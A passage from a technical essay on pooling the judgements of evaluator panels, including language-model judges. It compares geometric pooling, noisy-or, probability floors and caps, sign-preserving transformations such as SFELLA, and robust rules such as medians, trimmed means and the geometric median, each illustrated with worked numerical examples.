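| Calculation | Implied probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the harm probabilities, not rescaled | 6.2% |
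| Geometric pool | 9.2% |
| 100% minus the geometric mean of the safety probabilities | 38.7% |
| 100% minus the plain product of the safety probabilities | 91.3% |

The pooled value of 6.2% measures how strongly the evaluators agree that the action is harmful. A pooled value can be high only if every evaluator thinks harm is likely, and it is zero if even one evaluator gives harm a probability of zero.

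Panel B's safety probabilities are 98%, 98%, 95%, 95% and 10%, and their geometric mean is 61.3%. Subtracting this from 100% gives a harm figure of 38.7%, which measures how far the evaluators fall short of agreeing that the action is safe. If one evaluator were certain of harm, the geometric mean would be zero and the harm figure would be 100%. Designers who add up rewards after a log-sigmoid transformation are also multiplying safety-like probabilities.

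Neither figure is a proper probability of harm, because the two geometric means add up to only 67.5%. The missing 32.5% reflects the disagreement, and would be zero if all five evaluators gave the same estimate. The geometric pool divides each mean by their sum, so the pooled probability of harm is 6.2/67.5, or 9.2%. This is an estimate of what was originally asked, how likely this harm is given several opinions about it, but one evaluator's extreme confidence in either direction can override the other estimates.

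The 91.3% is the probability of harm in a different case, where each evaluator examines a separate hazard and the hazards occur independently. The action is then safe only if none of the hazards occurs. Multiplying the safety probabilities gives the chance of that, 8.7%, and subtracting it from 100% gives the probability of harm. This rule is known as noisy-or.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, describe two cases in which the hazards are not independent. If the less likely hazards occur only when the most likely one does, the probability of at least one hazard equals the highest estimate. If the hazards never occur together, it equals the sum of their probabilities, up to a maximum of 100%. For Panel B, the answer must lie between 90% and 100%, so whether the hazards are independent matters little here.

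Noisy-or overstates the risk when the hazards are not really separate. If twenty evaluators each give the same hazard a 5% chance, noisy-or produces a 64% chance of harm, while the geometric and linear pools stay at 5%. A panel that uses noisy-or this way will raise more false alarms with every evaluator it adds.

Tammet and colleagues measured the cost of such mistakes by simulating bets based on two evaluators' reports. They scored each rule by how much slower the bettor's wealth grew than if the bettor had known the true probabilities. With a shortfall of 0.1 bits per round, the bettor has half as much wealth after ten rounds as a bettor who knew the true probabilities.

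| How the two reports arise | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Product of odds | Noisy-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each is right under a different reading of the question | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 | 0.310 |
| Independent evidence about one event, with a 50% prior | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.276 |
| Separate, independent events, either of which is enough | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.269 | 0 |

Noisy-or is the best rule for separate hazards and by far the worst for the other two cases. The geometric pool is never the best of the four rules, but it is almost as good as the best rule in the first case and better than the linear pool in the second. It would be exactly right in the second case if both evaluators reported log-odds twice as large as their evidence justified. On real forecasts, however, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that averaging log-odds didn't consistently beat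 averaging probabilities.

Simple accuracy tests can hide these differences. Tammet and colleagues prove that with two evaluators and a threshold of 50%, the linear pool, the geometric pool and the product of odds always lead to the same decision. But thresholds for serious harm are usually much lower. If one evaluator puts the probability of harm at 1% and the other at 90%, the three rules give 45.5%, 23.2% and 8.3% respectively, so a panel that stops actions above 20% would allow this one only if it multiplied the odds.

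### Zeros, floors and caps

A probability of exactly 0% or 100% overrides everyone else in a geometric pool. If one member of Panel B says 0%, the product of the harm probabilities is zero, so the pooled probability is 0%. If one member says 100%, the product of the safety probabilities is zero, so the pooled probability is 100%. If one says 0% and another says 100%, both products are zero, so rescaling them means dividing zero by zero. Tammet and colleagues point out that software that returns 50% in this case does so by convention, because the rule doesn't define a result. Dietrich proves that if such total conflicts are allowed, there is no acceptable rule for most kinds of evidence, and the only acceptable rules for the rest depend on a single member.

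Statisticians have usually seen these vetoes as a serious defect, but Baccelli and Stewart (2020) argue in *Support for Geometric Pooling* that they can be an advantage. Suppose an action causes harm exactly when two safeguards both fail, and two evaluators initially consider all four combinations of working and failed safeguards equally likely. One then discovers that the first safeguard has failed, and the other that the second has. Each now gives harm a 50% chance, and so does the linear pool. But each has ruled out the states in which the safeguard they checked still works. In a geometric pool over all four states, their zeros eliminate everything except a double failure, so the pool gives harm a 100% chance.

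Baccelli and Stewart prove that geometric pooling always recovers the combined evidence in this way if the evaluators share a prior, learn only true facts and report a probability for every state. In the safeguards example, pooling reveals a danger that neither evaluator could see alone, but only because the panel asked about all four states. Pooling just the two 50% estimates of harm would give 50%. Splitting up the outcomes helps here because the evaluators used evidence to rule some of them out, whereas the toxicologist and the engineer merely had different opinions.

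Pettigrew and Weisberg think this result offers limited support for geometric pooling. Other rules have the same property, including one based on the harmonic mean. And someone who reports a probability for every state has usually revealed what they observed, so it would be simpler to ask them what they saw.

A zero is much more dangerous when it doesn't rest on conclusive evidence. If a panel is pooling probabilities of harm and an unreadable reply is recorded as zero, the pooled probability is zero even if every other evaluator thought harm was likely.

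Near-zero probabilities can have almost the same effect as zeros, even when nobody intends to pool anything. Most language models give each possible next word a score called a logit, then convert these scores into probabilities. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* that adding logits amounts to logarithmic, or geometric, pooling. A developer who averages two models' logits is therefore pooling their probabilities geometrically, and either model can nearly exclude a word by giving it a probability close enough to zero.

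The usual precaution is never to accept 0% or 100% for an uncertain outcome. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this "Cromwell's rule", after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. Panels can enforce it by setting a minimum and a maximum probability and moving any report outside that range to the nearest limit. They have to apply these limits to the individual reports before pooling, because once a 0% has reduced the pooled probability to zero, raising that result to one in a million doesn't restore the other evaluators' warnings.

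The choice of limits decides how strong the veto is. The table shows Panel B's geometric pool, normally 9.2%, when one evaluator gives an extreme answer:

| Floor and cap | One 2% evaluator says 0% | The 90% evaluator says 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 99% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 5.2% | 20.5% |
| 0.01% and 99.99% | 3.4% | 29.1% |
| 0.0001% and 99.9999% | 1.4% | 50.7% |
| None | 0% | 100% |

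With five equally weighted evaluators, lowering the floor tenfold reduces the pooled odds by about 37% when one of them says 0%. Programmers often pick a tiny floor just to avoid dividing by zero. In this panel, a floor of one in a million would let one overconfident evaluator reduce a 9.2% risk to 1.4%.

The floor and the cap don't have to be symmetric. Suppose one of the 2% evaluators says 0% and the dissenter says 100%. With symmetric limits, the two extremes cancel and the pooled probability is 12.4%, wherever the limits are. With a floor of 1% and a cap of 99.99%, it is 26.2%. A panel that fears missed harms more than false alarms might prefer the asymmetric limits, though they make it more vulnerable to an evaluator who says 100% too easily.

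Limits based on an evaluator's track record are better than limits chosen for convenience. If one in fifty of the actions an evaluator rated at 0% turned out to be harmful, the floor for that evaluator should be 2%. If only 90% of the actions rated at 100% turned out to be harmful, the cap should be 90%.

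## Geometric means and other transformations for scores that can be negative

A panel can always multiply probabilities, because they are never negative, but multiplying signed scores can give nonsense. Panel A's scores of +3, +2, +2, +1 and −6 have a product of −72, whose fifth root is −2.35. If the most enthusiastic evaluator moves from +3 to +5, the result falls to −2.61, so added benefit makes the action look worse. If the evaluator who gave +1 gives −1 instead, the product becomes +72 and the result +2.35, so a second report of harm turns a rejection into an approval.

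The geometric mean can also fail when a panel has an even number of scores. Without the +1, Panel A's four scores have a product of −72, which has no real fourth root. Software will return an error or a complex number, which is neither above nor below zero. If two evaluators give −4 and −9, the geometric mean is real, but it is +6 even though both scores are negative.

### Adding a constant first

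The usual repair is to add a constant that makes every score positive, take the geometric mean and subtract the constant again. For Panel A, the constant decides the answer:

| Constant added | Panel A's result |
|---|---|
| 6 | −6.0 |
| 7 | −1.2 |
| 10 | −0.4 |
| 20 | +0.1 |
| 100 | +0.35 |

With a constant of 6, the dissenter's score becomes zero, so the product is zero and the result equals the minimum. As the constant grows, the proportional differences between the scores shrink and the result approaches the mean, +0.4. The constant therefore sets how cautious the rule is, between the minimum and the mean. Panel A's action goes ahead with any constant above about 16.2, so a programmer who picks 20 because it is a round number allows the action without realizing that the choice of constant decided it.

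Setting the constant from the data is no safer. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, examines rules that add up roots or logarithms of people's well-being, which have the same problem with negative values. One repair is to set zero at the worst level that anyone reaches under any available option. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can either raise both by 1 or raise Bob alone by 3. Measured from the worst level, the options are (1, 1) and (0, 3), and a rule that adds square roots ranks helping both higher. If we add a third option that makes each of them 100 worse off, the first two become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and the rule ranks helping Bob alone higher. The geometric mean switches in the same way. Anyone who can add an option that has no chance of winning can therefore change which of the others wins.

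Shifting works better when the bottom of the scale has a meaning. In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that scores each step of a solution to an image-based problem from −1 to +1. To choose among several solutions, they add 1 to each step's reward, halve the result, add a tiny constant and take the geometric mean across the steps. In their main system, the original reward is twice the probability that the step is correct, minus 1. Adding 1 and halving recovers that probability, so the shift of 1 isn't arbitrary.

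They also shrink a step's reward towards zero when the step relies on a doubtful reading of the image. This weakens negative rewards as well as positive ones. A step with a reward of −0.9 would enter the geometric mean as 0.05, but if doubt about the image cuts the reward to −0.09, it enters as about 0.46.

The size of the tiny constant can also change which solution ranks higher. Suppose one solution has nine perfect steps and one that is certainly wrong, while another has ten steps that each have a 50% chance of being right. With a constant of 0.01, the first solution scores 0.64 and the second 0.51. With a constant of one in a million, the first scores 0.25 and the second 0.50, so the one wrong step is now enough to rank the first solution lower.

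Benchmarks that multiply component scores often set a floor on them, like the floors on probabilities in geometric pools. *VAHBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents that produce long videos, replaces any component below 0.05 with 0.05. It then multiplies completeness by weighted powers of quality and of "process", which covers reliability and honest reporting. Process has an exponent of one quarter, so an agent with a process score of zero still gets 47 out of 100 if everything else is perfect, compared with 18 if the floor were 0.001.

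A floor distorts signed scores much more than it distorts these components, which run from 0 to 1. Raising Panel A's −6 to 0.05 gives a geometric mean of +0.90. A score of −60 or −0.1 would give the same result. The rule could never produce a negative result, even if every panel member reported harm.

### Measuring from a disagreement point

Bargaining theory offers a principled way to choose the zero. It measures each person's gains from the disagreement point, which is what that person gets if the parties fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution is the option with the largest product of gains, called the Nash product, among those that leave nobody below the disagreement point. Without that restriction, two people's losses would multiply to a positive number, as if they were gains.

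If not acting is the disagreement point, the Nash solution excludes Panel A's action, and would still exclude it if the dissenter had scored it −0.1. It protects a dissenter much less when every score is positive. An action scored +4, +4, +4, +4 and +0.1 has a product of 25.6, so it beats an action that all five evaluators score +1. The Nash solution therefore lets any evaluator veto an action with a negative score, then chooses the remaining action with the highest product.

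The main advantage of the geometric mean is that each evaluator can use a different unit. If one evaluator switches from a scale of −1 to +1 to a scale of −10 to +10, the product of each option's scores grows tenfold and the ranking stays the same. With an arithmetic mean, the same switch would give that evaluator ten times as much influence.

In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, Garrabrant (2022) uses this property to argue for the Nash solution. Garrabrant argues that comparing different people's utilities makes no sense without some way of choosing units, and that the choice can make both of the obvious rules fail. If we maximize the sum of utilities, a Cookie Monster who gets "a bazillion utility" from each cookie should receive nearly all our resources. If we help whoever is worst off, nearly everything goes to Oscar the Grouch, whose utility never rises above a bazillionth.

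Garrabrant shows that if everyone can gain at once and we can randomize between options, we can choose units so that both rules select the Nash solution. But the argument still requires a zero point for each person, and everyone must be able to reach theirs at the same time.

That condition fails whenever every option harms somebody. *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Weymark and Tsui, 1997) studies continuous rankings that put one option above another whenever everyone is better off under it, and that don't depend on the unit used for each person's utilities. If all utilities are zero or more, such a ranking must come from a weighted geometric rule. If utilities can be negative, it must follow one person's utilities and ignore everyone else's. To avoid letting one member decide, a panel whose members report signed scores in units that can't be compared must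 find a common unit or give up one of the other conditions.

Economists who study how to divide chores have the same problem. *Matching Markets with Chores* (2024) notes that Nash bargaining, as usually stated, gives no meaningful result when utilities can be negative. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (2017), which covers mixtures of goods and bads, shows that the competitive division maximizes the product of utilities if everyone can end up above zero. If they can't all reach even zero, the competitive divisions are instead certain points on the efficient frontier, found from the product of people's losses, and there are often many of them.

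*The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* (2023) recommends a different substitute called leximin, which compares the lowest scores first and uses the next lowest to break ties. Leximin works with negative scores, but it requires comparing one person's score with another's, so people can no longer use different units.

### Geometric averaging and negative utility

A broader argument for geometric means concerns quantities that multiply over time. In *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*, Harwood gives the example of a fair coin toss that raises your wealth by 50% or lowers it by 40%. Starting from $100, your average wealth after one toss is $105, which makes the bet look good. But one head and one tail leave you with $90 in either order, and over many tosses your wealth shrinks by about 5% a toss. The geometric mean of $150 and $60 is $94.87, which reflects this loss.

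In *The Geometric Expectation*, Garrabrant points out that Nash bargaining, this approach to betting and logarithmic scoring of forecasts all maximize the average of a logarithm, which is the same as maximizing a geometric mean. Garrabrant suggests that people may naturally tend to reason this way and that the essay's readers have moved too far towards arithmetic averages.

One reader objected that most things worth maximizing, such as utility, can be negative. Another replied that adding a constant can make a bounded utility function positive. A third asked how large the constant should be, since the best option depends on it. Panel A's table shows this dependence.

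A better reply comes from a different puzzle. A bet with equal chances of paying one cent or $100 has a geometric mean of $1, which seems absurdly low. But the mean should be taken over the person's whole bank balance after the bet, which gives $1,048.81 for someone who starts with $1,000. The constant added to each payoff is then the person's existing balance, so it isn't arbitrary.

Some panels can use this reply. Suppose Panel A's scores estimate how many years of life a treatment would add or remove, and each evaluator is equally likely to be right. A patient who expects 20 more years would end up with 23, 22, 22, 21 or 14, with a geometric mean slightly above 20. A patient who expects 7 more years would end up with 10, 9, 9, 8 or 1, with a geometric mean of 5.8. The rule recommends treating only the first patient, which is at least a defensible view of the same six-year risk. The rule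 has no such justification when the scores are marks on a rubric, because the total then doesn't measure anything real.

Even when there is a real total, people can disagree about how much to include in it. Harwood imagines a captain whose fleet of one million people has been hit by debris. One plan is certain to leave 540,000 alive. The other has a 10% chance of saving everyone and a 90% chance of leaving 500,000 alive, for a geometric mean of about 536,000, so the captain should choose the safe plan. But if the captain also counts a second fleet of a million people, alive and light years away, the figures become 1,540,000 and about 1,544,000, which favor the risky plan.

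Harwood admits that this seems odd but partly defends it. A conservationist might reasonably take more risks with a colony of rare parrots after learning of another colony far away. This defence is plausible for survival and extinction, but much less plausible for a panel reviewing one patient or one release, because harm to the people affected is no smaller when others are safe.

In the discussion of *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility*, a critic rejects geometric averaging of utilities. In standard decision theory, a utility function only describes someone's choices, and adding a constant to it describes the same choices equally well. The result of geometric averaging therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of constant. This objection doesn't apply to averaging wealth or years of life, which have real zeros.

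### Transformations that keep the sign

A panel can also leave the zero point alone and transform each score before adding. The transformation must preserve each score's sign, but even then it can give severe harms too little weight. Cube roots preserve signs but turn −1 and −8 into −1 and −2, so a harm eight times as bad counts only twice as much. With Panel A's four favourable scores, the dissenter's score must be below −122 to stop the action if the panel adds cube roots, compared with below −8 if it uses the mean. Nebel rejects such powers for a related reason, which is that below zero they favour transferring well-being from the most miserable people to the less miserable.

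To protect harm reports, the transformation should grow steeper below zero and flatter above it. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tested several for AI agents with more than one goal. Their preferred version is split-function exp-log loss aversion, or SFELLA. It transforms a score x as follows:

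for x above 0: ln(cx + 1)

for x at or below 0: 1 − exp(−cx)

Here c is a scale factor, and the agent adds up the transformed scores for its goals. A panel can add up its evaluators' transformed scores in the same way. The transformation makes losses grow exponentially and gains grow logarithmically. The table applies the rule to Panel A and gives the threshold score at which the fifth evaluator would stop the action if the other four scores stayed the same.

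| Scale factor c | Panel A's total | Fifth score needed to stop the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −398 | −1.7 |
| 0.1 | −0.10 | −5.4 |
| 0.05 | +0.03 | −6.4 |
| Close to 0 | Just above 0 | −8.0 |

With a factor of 1, the dissenter's −6 becomes −402, and the four favourable scores add up to only 4.3 after the transformation. Each supporter would have to give a score of about 5 × 10⁴³ to cancel the −402. With a factor of 0.05, the same five scores narrowly favour the action. When the factor is very small, the curve is almost straight around zero, so the rule gives nearly the same result as the mean.

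At a factor of 1, SFELLA lets a single evaluator veto an action only if their score is negative enough. If scores can't go above +10, one member of a panel of five can stop the action by giving −2.4 or lower, whatever the others say, but four strong supporters can outweigh a −2. A single mild report, which may be noise, therefore need not stop the action, but a faulty evaluator who gives −10 still will. At a factor of 0.1, nobody has a veto, because four scores of +10 outweigh a −10.

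SFELLA needs scores with a real zero point. Smith and colleagues argue that an agent should compare each action with doing nothing, which has a value of zero, so a transformation should turn zero into zero and keep the sign of every other score. An earlier function, −exp(−x), turns zero into −1, so they add 1. The log-sigmoid used with some reward models turns zero into −0.69. Adding 7 to each of Panel A's scores changes SFELLA's result at a factor of 1 from −398 to +9.9, because it now treats the reported harm as a small benefit.

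Their other functions treat gains differently. Exponential loss aversion, or ELA, uses 1 − exp(−cx) for all scores, so no supporter can contribute more than 1. Linear-exponential loss aversion, or LELA, adds cx to that, so gains keep growing in proportion to the score. Panel A's totals are:

| Scale factor c | SFELLA | ELA | LELA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −398 | −399 | −397 |
| 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.11 | +0.09 |
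| 0.05 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.13 |

Because ELA limits gains, a single score below −ln(n) stops the action in a panel of n evaluators with a factor of 1, however high the other scores are. This threshold is −1.6 for five evaluators, −3.0 for twenty and −4.6 for a hundred, so one severe report can still stop the action in a large panel, whereas the mean would dilute it.

A fourth function, squared error based alignment (SEBA), adds performance scores unchanged and subtracts the squares of "alignment" scores, which measure violations and can't rise above zero. A panel could use it if one member checks only for harm. If Panel A's dissenter is such a member, the total is 8 − 36 = −28. A good alignment score can never offset a bad score elsewhere, because the best possible alignment score is zero. But SEBA is also sensitive to scale, since dividing all the scores by ten makes the total positive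 (0.8 − 0.36 = +0.44).

### Why scale matters

Smith and colleagues tested their functions in four small gridworlds, simulated grids in which an agent learns by trial and error. Each gridworld had a performance goal and an alignment goal. In BreakableBottles, the agent carries bottles to a destination and loses points for dropping them. In Sokoban, it pushes a box out of its way, and the shorter route traps the box in a corner. They compared their functions with TLOᴬ, an older rule that first secures a set level of alignment and then maximizes performance.

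With the original rewards, SFELLA averaged 6.5 during training in BreakableBottles, compared with 1.8 for TLOᴬ. In Sokoban it averaged −10.3, compared with +10.8. The experimenters then multiplied the alignment rewards by different amounts:

| Alignment rewards multiplied by | SFELLA, BreakableBottles | SFELLA, Sokoban | TLOᴬ, Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.4 | −15.0 | −15.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | −15.0 | −15.0 |
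| 1 | 6.5 | −10.3 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| 100 | −3.5 | 3.8 | 10.5 |

SFELLA did best at a multiplier of 1 in one world and 10 in the other. After training, the best new function and TLOᴬ performed about equally well. The experiments tested agents weighing two goals in toy worlds, so they are weak evidence about panels of evaluators. But the sensitivity to scale follows from the mathematics and will appear in any panel that uses such a function.

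Nebel proves a general version of this. Suppose a rule adds up transformed scores, and each extra point counts for less the higher the score already is. Such a rule cannot cover both positive and negative scores and give the same ranking at every scale. If a gain of 1 exactly cancels a loss of w, then doubling both produces a net harm, because a gain of 2 counts for less than twice a gain of 1 and a loss of 2w counts for more than twice a loss of w.

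Many economists regard that as disqualifying because they think a decision shouldn't depend on whether we measure in miles or kilometres. Nebel replies that they have confused a change of unit with a change in the thing measured. Doubling every real harm and benefit may be a good reason to decide differently, even though relabelling them isn't, and a rule can treat the two cases differently if its constants have units. For a panel, c is therefore specific to a particular scale. If the evaluators switch from scoring between −10 and +10 to scoring between −1 and +1, c must be ten times as large.

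This makes the answer consistent, but somebody still has to choose c, which is easier to discuss as a trade-off between scores. For example, a panel of five might decide that one −5 should outweigh four scores of +2. For SFELLA, c must then be at least about 0.13, and the panel can check whether it accepts the results of that choice for other combinations of scores.

A simpler rule avoids the problem of scale by multiplying every negative score by a fixed penalty before adding up all the scores. With a penalty of 2, Panel A's total is 8 − 12 = −4, and it stays negative whether the evaluators score out of 1, 10 or 100. Any penalty above 4/3 would stop the action. Nebel's proof doesn't apply, because this rule is linear on each side of zero and bends only at zero. However, the rule treats one score of −6 as no worse than six scores of −1, and enough mildly positive scores will still outweigh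 any harm.

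## Medians, trimmed means and other rules that discount outliers

Rules that amplify severe reports of harm also amplify the mistakes of faulty evaluators. To guard against faulty inputs, statisticians usually limit how far any single score can move the result. Their simplest tool is the median, the middle score once the scores are in order, or the average of the two middle scores if there is an even number. A trimmed mean drops the k highest and k lowest scores and averages the rest. With five scores and k = 2, only the middle score remains, so the trimmed mean is the median.

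The table applies these rules to Panel A's signed scores (+3, +2, +2, +1 and −6) and Panel B's probabilities of serious harm (2%, 2%, 5%, 5% and 90%). The last column shows how many of the five evaluators can be broken without any risk that the rule's result ends up arbitrarily far from the other scores.

| Rule | Panel A | Panel A with −60 instead of −6 | Panel B | Broken evaluators tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
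| Mean | +0.4 | −10.4 | 20.8% | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | +1.67 | +1.67 | 4% | 1 |
| Median | +2 | +2 | 5% | 2 |

The median and the trimmed mean would also be the same if Panel A's dissenter had scored the action +1, or if Panel B's had said 5%. Both panels would go ahead under either rule, assuming Panel B stops actions with more than a 10% chance of serious harm.

### Why one score can't move a median far

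If one of five scores falls by 54 points, the mean falls by 54/5, or 10.8, and a larger fall would lower it further, without limit. The median is the middle score, and replacing any one of Panel A's scores with any number leaves it between +1 and +2.

An estimator's breakdown point is the largest share of its inputs that can be corrupted without moving its output arbitrarily far. In a panel of five, this is 0% for the mean, 20% for the trimmed mean with k = 1 and 40% for the median. The median's breakdown point approaches 50% as the panel grows, and a trimmed mean matches it only by trimming everything except the middle one or two scores.

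A rule with a high breakdown point can still give a result with the wrong sign. Scores of +3, +2, +1, −1 and −2 have a median of +1, but if the most favourable evaluator malfunctions and reports −10 instead of +3, the median becomes −1. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa claim that two unreliable jurors out of five can't corrupt the median in their medical jury. The claim fails when both err in the same direction. If three reliable jurors score an answer 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for harm and two unreliable ones both give 1, the median rises from 0.3 to 0.5, which is above the jury's threshold of 0.4.

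With an odd number of evaluators and no scores of exactly zero, the median always has the same sign as the majority. The proof takes two lines:

- Suppose most of the 2m + 1 scores are positive. Then at most m are negative, so the score in position m + 1, counting from the lowest, is positive.
- That score is the median. Reversing all the signs proves the same for a negative majority.

Checking whether the median is above zero is equivalent to taking a majority vote, so the sizes of the scores don't affect the decision. *DLawBench* uses the median of three judges so that if one is unusually strict or lenient, the other two settle the score. When a judge comes from the same company as the model under test, the benchmark excludes it and averages the remaining two scores, so a single low score that would have had no effect on the median of three counts for half of the average.

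When an even-sized panel splits equally between harm and benefit, the median depends only on the mildest score on each side. For scores of −9, −1, +2 and +3, the median is +0.5, the average of −1 and +2. It would be the same if the −9 were −90.

### What trimming deletes

Trimming k scores from each end discards the k lowest scores, however severe the harm they represent. If more than k evaluators report harm, trimming removes the most severe reports and keeps milder ones. Suppose five evaluators give −60, −1, +2, +2 and +3. Two of them judge the action harmful, but the trimmed mean with k = 1 drops the −60 and the +3 and gives +1, while the ordinary mean is −10.8.

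People often trim a fixed percentage of scores from each end, commonly between 5% and 25%. In a panel of five, a 10% trim is half a score, which common statistical software rounds down to zero, so the result is the ordinary mean. In a panel of twenty, the same setting removes two scores from each end, including the two most severe harm reports. A programmer who adds evaluators to make a panel safer can therefore cause the most severe reports to be discarded.

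Some versions of trimming discount a lone dissenter even more. Acharya and colleagues describe one that drops the scores farthest from the mean, whether high or low. Dropping one score from Panel A this way removes the −6 and leaves the four favourable scores, which average +2. A Winsorized mean keeps the number of scores the same but replaces each extreme score with the nearest remaining one. Panel A's −6, a report of serious harm, becomes +1, a mild endorsement.

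Other systems look for outliers and attribute them to the evaluator. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) describes a toolkit for evaluating language models that uses statistical outlier detection to identify "rogue judges", though it also displays each judge's reasoning. A common test flags scores more than two standard deviations from the mean, but in a panel of five no score can be that far out, because an extreme score also inflates the standard deviation. Panel A's −6 is 1.96 standard deviations below the mean, and a −60 would be 2.00. A test based on distance from the median avoids this problem. In Panel A the typical distance is 1 point, and the dissenter's is 8.

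### When each evaluator gives several scores

Evaluators often score several attributes at once, such as an answer's helpfulness and honesty. Taking the median of each attribute separately can produce a combination that no evaluator gave. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies wargame umpires' methods to AI judges, each judge gave a difficulty and a modifier that together implied odds. On one submission, four judges seemed to disagree strongly because their difficulties ranged from 11 to 17, but their implied odds ranged only from 0.50 to 0.75. Taking separate medians of difficulty and modifier gave a different ruling from taking the median of the implied odds in 307 of 378 cases.

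Taking the medians of probability and loss separately can also hide a danger. Suppose one evaluator estimates an 80% chance of losing 10 points, another a 5% chance of losing 200, and a third a 5% chance of losing 10. Their expected losses are 8, 10 and 0.5 points, with a median of 8. The separate medians are a 5% chance and a loss of 10 points, which give an expected loss of only 0.5. Two of the three evaluators expect a substantial loss, one because of an unusually high probability and the other because of an unusually large loss, and the separate medians discard both of those numbers.

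The geometric median keeps each evaluator's scores together as one point in space and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. A computer can start at the mean, weight each point by 1 divided by its distance from the current estimate, average again and repeat until the estimate settles. The weight cancels the distance, so every point pulls on the estimate equally hard, however far away it is.

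The geometric median is unrelated to the geometric mean and works with negative scores. When each evaluator gives only one score, it is the ordinary median. With several scores per evaluator, it still has the same breakdown point as the ordinary median, and a lone dissenter has just as little effect on it. If more than half of the evaluators give identical scores on every attribute, the geometric median equals those scores whatever the others report.

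### Tests with deliberately corrupted judges

The usual model of faulty inputs is Huber contamination, after the statistician Peter Huber, who introduced it in 1964. Each input comes from a working source with probability 1 − α and from an arbitrary distribution with probability α. Acharya and colleagues apply it to panels of language models. They assume that a working judge's errors average out to zero, while a broken judge may output anything. The expected mean score is then

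true value + α × (average broken score − true value)

If an action is worth +2 and each judge has a 10% chance of breaking and reporting −10, the expected mean is +0.8 for any number of judges. If the working judges all score the action positive, the median of five judges can be negative only if at least three break. This happens 0.9% of the time if judges break independently.

Their method, RoPoLL, replaces the mean with the geometric median. They tested it using 13 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models as judges, with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, on three benchmarks: HelpSteer 2, which has human ratings of five attributes from 0 to 4; HelpSteer 3, which has human preferences between two answers, converted to a scale from −4 to +4; and UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4's ratings of four attributes from 1 to 5. They formed committees of three judges and corrupted up to 50% of the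 judges' reports in four ways.

| Corruption | What the judge's report becomes | Typical error of the geometric median and the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 on every attribute | Within 0.3 of each other |
| Inverted | The mirror image of the correct scores | Within 0.3 of each other |
| Random extremes | The top or bottom mark on each attribute, at random | 1.18 and 1.45 (HelpSteer 2, 30% corrupted) |
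| Wild values | Values scattered widely around 10 points above the correct scores | 9.2 and about 4,951 (HelpSteer 2, 40% corrupted) |

The enormous gain in the last row is little help in choosing a rule. An error of 9.2 is still useless on HelpSteer 2's scale, which ends at 4, and software that rejected scores outside the scale would have removed most of the wild values before any pooling. The result for random extremes is more informative, because every corrupted score is still within the scale. The geometric median cut the error by 19% and also beat taking the median of each attribute separately. It couldn't remove all the error, because when 30% of reports are corrupt, at least two of the three judges give corrupt reports on 22% of the items.

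The same committee, with 38 billion parameters in total, also had a lower error than a single judge with 675 billion, whose error was 1.55. But 30% of that judge's reports were also corrupt, and there were no other judges to offset them. The comparison with averaging is fairer because it uses the same three judges.

Averaging did slightly better than the other rules in a control experiment where Acharya and colleagues, instead of corrupting reports, replaced some of them with the correct scores plus random noise (standard deviation 0.8). All the rules became more accurate as the share of replacements rose, evidently because the noisy copies were closer to the correct scores than the judges' own reports. With no corruption, the geometric median's error was up to 6.4% higher than the mean's, and typically 0.9% higher. That is a small loss of accuracy in exchange for protection against broken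 judges. But the experiments couldn't measure how much accuracy is lost by ignoring a dissenter who is right, because every injected outlier was wrong by design. None of the benchmarks rated harm, either.

A robust rule such as the median is a poor remedy for the natural failures in these data, which are unreadable replies recorded as zeros. The software can already detect which replies it failed to read, so a panel can record them as missing and ask again, which makes a median unnecessary for this purpose. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa's program asked the juror again with a simpler question for 2.2% of almost 100,000 scores, and it always got an answer.

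### Telling an informed dissenter from a broken one

After these repairs, a panel may still contain one plausible-looking score far from the rest. The median gives the right answer if Panel A's dissenter is broken, but the wrong one if the dissenter is the only evaluator who read the full record. No rule based only on the scores can be right in both cases.

In Huber's terms, contamination is 20% in the first case and 80% in the second. Robust estimators must assume that it is below 50% because, as Acharya and colleagues explain, a broken majority could imitate any true value. They also prove that some uncertainty remains even when most judges work properly. Suppose working judges' errors have a standard deviation of 1 and each judge has a 20% chance of being broken. An action worth +0.3 whose broken judges tend to score low can then produce the same distribution of scores as an action worth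 −0.3 whose broken judges tend to score high, so no number of judges would reveal which action it was.

Dissent is also too common to treat as a malfunction. In Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa's data, a single juror was farthest from the median, by more than 0.05, in 48% of the sets of five scores. OLMo-32B was that juror in 2.6% of the sets and Gemma3-27B in 13.5%, so a lone warning from OLMo is more unusual. Only evidence from outside the panel can show whether it is also more often right.

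**Track records.** Suppose 5% of actions are harmful and an evaluator flags 60% of those. If it also flags 2% of harmless actions, 61% of its flags are correct, but this falls to 14% if it flags 20% of harmless actions. Overall accuracy can hide this difference. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a model judge agreed with the author's risk labels on 72.2% of 54 items but missed all 11 that the author had labelled risky. A judge that always answered "no risk" would have agreed on 79.6%.

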